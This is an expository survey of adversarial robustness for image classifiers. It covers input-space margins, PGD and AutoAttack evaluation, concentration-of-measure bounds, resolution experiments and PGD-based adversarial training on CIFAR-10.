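# Adversarial training, margin methods and other ways to make high-dimensional classifiers robust to small input changes

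## What an input-space margin is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. A neural network that correctly labels nearly every photograph in a test set will usually mislabel nearly all of them after changes that a person would hardly notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but a good share of them failed when others tested them, so how robustness is measured matters almost as much as the defences do.

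### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For a colour image, the input is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane, so each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each one has 150,528 numbers.

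A neural network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two logits tie. The input-space margin of an image, or just its margin, is the distance from that image to the nearest point that the network assigns to another class.

The input-space margin is different from the logit gap, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 makes the logit gap 1,000 times larger but doesn't change any image's predicted label or margin. A network can therefore assign extremely high confidence to an image that is very close to the decision boundary.

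Measuring the distance between two images requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. Shifting each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of size 8/255 in ℓ∞ and about 1.74 in ℓ2.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Image files normally store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Changes within these budgets should be too small to alter the true class, since a cat with every pixel eight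 levels off is still plainly a cat. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed within the budget so that the classifier gets it wrong although its true class is unchanged.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share for which the network correctly classifies both the input and every other point within the budget ε. These are the inputs that the network classifies correctly with a margin larger than ε. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore doesn't measure how far an image's margin exceeds 8/255.

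### The linear case

For a deep network nobody can write the margin down as a formula. For a linear classifier with two classes it takes one line. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the image, w a list of weights and b a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. A change δ to the image moves the score by w·δ. If each number may move by at most ε, the most harmful choice moves every one of them by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. With an ℓ2 budget the best direction is straight along w, and the score moves by ε‖w‖₂. The margin is the ε at which this movement just cancels the score:

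$$\text{margin}(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*}$$

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual of the norm used to measure the input change, so it is the ℓ1 norm for changes measured in ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm for changes measured in ℓ2.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights that are all +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 input numbers by up to 8/255 can move the score by 3,072 × 8/255, about 96. If a coin flip decides the direction of each 8/255 change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.7. The ratio between the two is the square root of the dimension, which is about 55 here and about 388 at ImageNet size.

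Whether 96 is a large change depends on how large the scores usually are. For images of random noise, with every number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this classifier's scores have a standard deviation of exactly 16. The chosen change moves the score by six standard deviations, and the random one moves it by about a tenth of one. An image with a score of 16 has an ℓ∞ margin of 16/3,072, a little over one brightness level. These figures are rough for real images, because photographs are not random noise and a pixel that is already fully black or white can only move one way.

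In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise mainly because many tiny input changes, all pushing the output the same way, add up to a large change in the output. They demonstrated this with a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered by up to 0.25 per pixel, though people can still read the altered images.

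The picture also explains why random noise is a poor test of robustness and a poor defense. In the same work, a small neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, and one trained on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by 0.25 still misclassified 86.2%. Random shifts almost never line up with the weights, so training on them gives the network almost no information about the direction that causes the errors.

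The linear picture leaves out a good deal, though. High dimension does not make the margin small by itself. If two classes differ by a steady amount in every pixel, in the directions of the weights, then the scores of real images grow with the dimension too, and the margin stays where it was. The formula needs the actual scores, and those depend on the data and on what the classifier has learned. (A separate line of argument, from concentration of measure, tries to get small margins out of high-dimensional geometry alone.)

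Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network's output can in principle stay constant around each training image and change in between, whereas a linear score has the same slope everywhere. So the argument explains why networks that behave almost linearly are fragile, but it does not show that a robust network is impossible.

A deep network's function is also curved, so the most harmful direction changes as the input moves, and a single straight step can miss an adversarial example within the budget. Determining whether an image has one therefore requires a search.

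### Searching for a harmful change

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of both attack and defence. PGD assumes the attacker knows the network completely. The attacker needs a loss, a number that rises as the network does worse. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is calculated by converting the logits into probabilities and taking minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

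The search starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every number a small step α in the harmful direction. Some numbers may now lie more than ε from their original values, or outside the range from 0 to 1, and the attacker resets those to the nearest allowed value. That is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and goes again, typically for 10 to 100 steps:

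$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, y the correct class and Π the projection. The attacker can repeat the whole run from other random starting points, and one success in any run is enough. (The name says descent although the loss goes up. The attacker is descending on its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that the search never finds. They also found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear account would not predict.

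Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's frequent failures in practice to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to follow. Large logits are enough to cause this, and they need not move the boundary, as the thousandfold rescaling showed. This is a case of gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attack without changing the margins. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% robust accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under a mix of attacks.

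That mix was AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size: they begin with steps of 2ε, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from the logit gap,

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

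where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant cancels out of the fraction, so a defender gains nothing by inflating them. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, which amounts to estimating the margin directly. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

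AutoAttack has no settings to adjust for each defence, so an evaluator who is careless or hopes the defence works cannot weaken the attack by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

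### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack proves that a classifier isn't robust on that image, because anyone can check the altered image, but a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. The robust accuracy that papers report is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

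A proof gives a lower bound on a classifier's true robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that a verifier must prove that the correct class's logit stays above every other logit at every point of the allowed region. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Complete verifiers solve it exactly, but their running time can grow exponentially. Incomplete verifiers compute a pessimistic estimate instead.

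The simplest such estimate, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the image with the interval from ε below it to ε above it and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. The result is a box that contains every output the attacker could produce, along with many that the attacker could not. If the correct class has the highest score even at the worst corner of the box, no attack within ε can succeed. Otherwise, the image may still be safe, but this method cannot prove it. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

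The lower bound from proofs and the upper bound from attacks can be close. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% proved robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The networks near the top of the leaderboard have no comparable lower bound. Croce and colleagues note that proofs tend to underestimate robustness badly when a network was not trained to be provable, so they chose to measure only upper bounds. The small network's proved figure appears only as a remark beside its entry.

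RobustBench scores each entry with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness when they classify, or run an optimization loop for each input. These designs often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust, and no standard test evaluates all of them well.

As of April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, for a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with 93.68% clean accuracy. This robust accuracy is about 26 points below the 99.50% clean accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports for the best classifiers built without regard to attacks. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% accuracy under attack.

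Bunzel uses a slightly higher figure, 75.28%, for the most robust model. It is the AutoAttack score from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operator to the same 93.68% network to block small variations of its internal features around their mean. The operator is flat over a range, so its gradient there is zero. When testers used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operator.

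In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher robust accuracy, 76.63% at the same budget, for a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. This randomness makes the network ineligible for the RobustBench leaderboard under the usual rules. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs, and they say the result is not directly comparable with RobustBench's. Averaging is often effective against randomized defences, but Croce and colleagues warn that it is not always enough, so 76.63% is probably a looser upper bound on true robust accuracy than 73.71%.

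## Two concentric spheres: when high dimension forces small margins

Even the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. High-dimensional geometry may be part of the reason. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set of appreciable size, a property called concentration of measure. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, almost every correctly classified input should have an error nearby.

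In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on a dataset so simple that they could calculate most of what they needed.

### No errors in 20 million points

The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre in 500 dimensions, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. To draw a point, the experimenter picks 500 independent Gaussian numbers and rescales the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3, with equal probability. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly. The classes don't overlap, every label is correct, and the experimenter can generate unlimited training data.

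Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million such points. It made no mistakes on 10 million fresh points from each sphere.

To look for errors, they used PGD but rescaled the point to its original length after each step, which kept it on its own sphere and so in its own class. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

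(This distance isn't quite the margin, because a wrongly labelled point may lie even closer just off the sphere. The ideal classifier has a margin of 0.15 at every inner point, since its boundary is at 1.15, but it has no errors on the sphere at any distance.)

Two-dimensional slices through the space show how a network can be this accurate and this fragile. In a slice along random directions, the decision boundary is almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. In a slice spanned by two directions that the attack found, the network misclassifies the outer sphere's entire circle. Such slices make up so little of the space that none of 20 million random points landed in one.

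The effect also depended on the dimension. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. In 100 dimensions the average distance settled at about 0.7.

A simpler network shows the mechanism exactly. It squares its hidden units and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where z is the input after a rotation and the α are 500 coefficients that depend on the learned weights. This network is right everywhere on both spheres if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data it reached such a solution. With a million training points it again made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives the count as 325 in one place and 394 in another.)

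The wrong coefficients do no harm on typical points because their errors cancel. On the inner sphere each z² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the 500 coefficients, and only that average has to be right. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too large, which gives that coefficient more weight in the sum. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of such a network at between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for any test set to reveal.

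Ordinary training can even create errors. A network that started at a perfect solution began to make them within 1,000 steps of further training. Its average loss kept falling, while its loss at the worst points rose steeply.

### The cap bound

Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that, for a given μ, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the piece of the sphere beyond a flat cut. The average distance to a cap is therefore an upper bound for any error set of the same size.

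Let the cap contain all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and in high dimension a single coordinate is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap then holds a share μ of the sphere when h = Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it has to travel a distance of about h to get into the cap:

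$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For n = 500, the square root is 22.4. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance because the tails of the normal distribution thin out quickly. The distance is also inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so with 150,528 dimensions, the size of an ImageNet photograph, a 1% error rate on the sphere would give 0.006.

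Real networks came close to this bound, though they could have done much worse. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and five amounts of data, with four runs of each combination. They measured the error rate and the average distance to an error at various points in training, and the results fell near the cap curve for all three designs. The first network's average distance of 0.18 was somewhat below the curve, which allows 0.23 even at an error rate of one in ten million. On this dataset, then, a defence has to remove errors, because it can hardly gain anything by rearranging them.

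The same thing happens in linear classification. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) considered only attacks that leave an input's true score unchanged. For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1, their formula gives the share of inputs whose predicted label such an attack of ℓ2 size ε can flip as 2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1, where d is the dimension and θ is the angle between the learned weights and the true ones.

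At an angle of 10 degrees, the classifier gets 5.6% of inputs wrong in any dimension. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can flip about 30% of the inputs in 500 dimensions and over 99.9% in 50,000. If the angle is exactly zero, no such attack exists. As with the spheres, a small error in what the classifier has learned lets an attacker flip far more inputs when the dimension is high.

### From spheres to photographs

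Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from the sphere to every concentrated space. If the error region holds, say, 1% of the data, concentration implies that at least half of all points lie close to it, and applying concentration again shows that nearly all points lie close to that half. Many standard spaces are concentrated, including any in which the n parts of an input are independent, where an attacker needs to change only about √n of the parts.

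The parts of a photograph are far from independent. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, therefore assumed that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a random Gaussian vector into a picture. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class takes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images with another class within distance η is at least

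$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2L this comes to 83%. The bound also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues reasoned that if people are hard to fool with small changes, then natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

They also compared the bound with real networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 that takes 100 random numbers as input. For a quarter of the images, the bound guarantees a harmful change no larger than 10% of the image's length. A change of only 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. These changes are 500 and 50 times smaller than the bound, so something else was limiting the networks' robustness.

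Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut off 1% of the images with a plane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the cut-off region was 6.59, while the average distance to an error of a plain network with a 0.7% error rate was only 1.3. Digits vary widely in a few directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a sphere has the same spread in every direction, so an error set for digits can in principle stay much farther away.

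Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. They look for a set that contains a fixed share of the images and has as few other images as possible within ε. This estimates the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier whose error rate equals that share. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, because the distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they raised the estimate from about 82% to above 93%, while the best network reaches 73.71%.

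They concluded that concentration isn't the main cause of the weakness, at least on these benchmarks. That seems right, though nobody knows how to reach 93%. No network makes all its errors in one slab of the image space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) required the error set to consist of images with uncertain labels, as the errors of real classifiers tend to, and the estimates were lower in every setting tried.

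### Data spread over a cube, and data packed into corners

All the bounds that start from an error set have nothing to say about a perfect classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed that exception. Images with values from 0 to 1 lie in an n-dimensional cube. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume. The rest of the cube is then a large set, and nearly every point of the cube is close to it, including nearly every point of the class. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or changes its answer within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

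$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, where data spread evenly over the whole cube would have density 1. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that later authors corrected from its proof.)

If ten classes divide the cube evenly and each fills its share uniformly, U is 10, and at ε = 1 the bound is 93%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but distances in the cube grow with it. Two random points in a cube of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are about 23 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison. The theorem counts every change of label, including those where the true class changes too. The bound is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes, where it usually gives no information at size limits like 8/255.

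The strength of the bound depends on U. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, where their density is very high. This makes U large, and once U is large enough, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees anything.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robust classifiers need this kind of packing. They call such data "concentrated", but "localized" is a better word because it avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Scale the images to fit in a ball of radius 1, and consider the region that a classifier assigns to one class. Removing a layer of thickness ε from the region leaves a core of points with a margin of at least ε. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of sets, implies that this core has at most (1−ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. With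 ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, that is less than one part in 20 trillion. A classifier can be robust on most of a class only if most of the class fits into such a core.

Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues showed that one exists if the regions are also separated, so that each region barely overlaps the others even after the others are expanded by 2ε in every direction. The classifier labels every point within ε of a region with that region's class.

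In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, also on a sphere, all the points of one class lie within distance 0.1 of a pole, with their distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread uniformly over the rest of the sphere, so in high dimension nearly all of it lies near the equator. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the two classes. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can push only the outermost tenth of the polar class across the cut, and almost none of the other class. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative here because the density at the pole is infinite. Pal and colleagues prove only that such classifiers exist, and give no general way to train one.

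### The same photographs at rising resolution

Whether real classes are localized, and whether that helps as images get larger, are empirical questions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank three sets of high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The number of dimensions therefore ranges from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject matter stays the same. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

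They measured localization by drawing the smallest box around each class, with sides along the directions in which the class varies, and computing how fast the box's volume shrinks with dimension. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the dimension, so e^(−λ) is the typical length of a side. The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 45% of the pixel range to about 5%. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

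These boxes are only a rough measure of a class's size. A box in n dimensions has no volume unless it contains more than n images, so the researchers had to pad each class to at least 30,000 images with flipped, cropped and filtered copies. A box around 300 seed photographs and their copies may well be smaller than the true class. Boxes around whole datasets shrank nearly as fast as those around single classes, so much of the effect comes from large photographs being smooth. The boxes also don't show whether the classes stay apart.

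Still, with λ = 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker changes a typical pixel by at least half the full range from black to white. Actual attacks need a change of only a few levels out of 255.

If localization were all that mattered, networks should have become more robust as images got larger. The researchers tested this by training 192 networks. They used four designs, without a defence and with each of three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and a denoising filter), at four image sizes on three datasets. They attacked every network with PGD and recorded the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each size into more familiar units.

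| Dataset | Typical change per value at 64 pixels (levels of 255) | At 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per pixel fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.7. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the mean squared change, which fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30 and over 20 for ResynthDB. The total length of the change grew, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that would have kept the change equally visible. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. On the other two datasets, the most robust design changed with size.

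Attackers could also easily choose which wrong answer the network gave. Forcing a particular error required 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an attack that accepted any error, averaged over target classes.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks. Geometry does not impose a hard limit, however. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 256-pixel image produces a 64-pixel image and never increases the mean squared change. A classifier that averages first and then applies a good 64-pixel network is therefore at least as hard to fool, per pixel, as that network is on 64-pixel images. Training at 256 pixels does not find this classifier or a better one, although in principle it could.

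Shafahi and colleagues had proved an exact version of this for digits enlarged by copying each pixel into a block. The best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same at every size, yet ordinarily trained networks became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues attributed differences between datasets to the complexity of the images rather than to dimension. The CIFAR-10 network was much more fragile than the network for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two datasets have almost the same number of dimensions.

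The networks themselves may be part of the cause, since untrained networks with random weights respond more steeply to their input as its dimension grows. This effect can't be the whole cause, because one of the four designs in the 2026 experiments resizes every image to 224 pixels and passes it through a fixed, pretrained encoder, and its tolerance on Food-30 still fell by a similar factor.

### Shrinking the input as a defence

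The averaging argument also suggests that shrinking every image before classifying it could be a defence. The attacker can still change all the original pixels, but averaging cancels most of the fine detail in the change.

The ResNet-50 results on Food-30 give a rough idea of how much shrinking the image could help. At 400 pixels, a typical change of 0.33 levels per value fooled an ordinarily trained network. At 64 pixels, it took 0.94 levels. Adversarial training helped more, raising the figure to 1.9 levels at 400 pixels, and combining it with the smaller image size raised it to 4.5. The 64-pixel figures come from attacks on images that were already small, so they apply to a shrinking step only if that step averages the original pixels. If it reads only a few of them, the attacker can concentrate on those.

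Defences that simplify an image without reducing its size have mostly worked poorly. In the same Food-30 test at 400 pixels, JPEG compression lowered the tolerable change from 0.33 levels to 0.28, and denoising raised it only to 0.41. Shafahi and colleagues note that by 2018 attackers had broken earlier defences based on JPEG compression and on auto-encoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and rebuild it. Compression discards some information, but an attacker can put the harmful change into what remains.

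Shrinking images lowers accuracy, because the discarded detail also helps to tell classes apart. In the 2026 experiments, the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on unaltered images. When the attacker could make only very small changes, the high-resolution networks sometimes still gave more correct answers, because their advantage on unaltered images outweighed the accuracy they lost to the attack.

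## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training means attacking the training images anew at every step and training the network on the altered images. In the Food-30 experiment, it helped far more than JPEG compression or denoising. Most later versions are based on the one Mądry and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 in 2017, which used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack.

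### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training adjusts the network's weights to minimize it. If the maximum cross-entropy loss for an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half at every allowed point, so no attack within ε can succeed on that image.

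Training requires the gradient of this objective with respect to the weights, and the worst change δ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem (1967) shows that the gradient can be computed without differentiating through this dependence. If δ* maximizes the loss for the current weights, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst δ, but near a maximum that shift affects the loss only to second order. The trainer can therefore find the worst change, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the altered image.

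Training real networks with PGD violates the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the loss has continuous gradients, but common units such as ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, make the gradients discontinuous. It also assumes an exact maximum, and PGD finds only an approximate one. A poor approximation can give a misleading direction for updating the weights, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out.

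Even when the maximum is exact, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if two different changes to an image tie for the highest loss. If the loss gradients with respect to the weights at these two changes, g₁ and g₂, point in partly opposite directions, a step against g₁ lowers the loss at the first change but raises it at the second. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this flaw and a 2023 fix, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples per image to choose the step.

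Near-ties for the highest loss around an image are probably common, since when Mądry and colleagues searched repeatedly around one image, they found widely separated points with almost the same loss. They ultimately justified the method empirically, by showing that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

### The training loop

With today's usual settings for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, the trainer does the following for each batch of images:

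1. Draw a random starting change δ, with every number between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Improve δ with ten PGD steps of 2/255, leaving the weights as they are.
3. Freeze δ and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights.

Ten steps can move a value by 20 levels, more than the 16-level width of its allowed range, so the search can recover from a bad starting point. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, which can move a value by 14 levels.

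Their wide residual network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. By the standards of the field, the later AutoAttack lowered the last figure only slightly, to the 44% reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023).

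Attackers who could not see the network's weights did worse. The network kept 64.2% accuracy when they used seven-step PGD to compute their changes on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had ordinary rather than adversarial training.

Network size also mattered. In tests on handwritten digits, very small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues argue that this happens because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

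### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Adversarially trained networks can become less robust on test images as training goes on, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse. When Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. Both accuracies are for ten-step PGD.

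"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" uses the term robust overfitting for a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues, and reports it on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger or smaller networks did not prevent it.

The simplest fix is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. With 1,000 such images, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small standard network) reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the weights on the test set itself raised this only to 53.3%.

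Other common remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalising large weights, masking out parts of images and blending pairs of images gave between 44.8% and 51.2% accuracy on attacked images. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%. Rice and colleagues also found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the newer methods of the time, so much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping.

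Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar{w}\leftarrow\tau\,\bar{w}+(1-\tau)\,w$$

The trainer uses the averaged copy as the final network. With τ = 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 steps, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 at batch size 128.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured the effect of averaging on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and early stopping. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, a large gain for 1% more training time, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. The network trained without averaging only equals the 2017 result of Mądry and colleagues, though it is much smaller than theirs.

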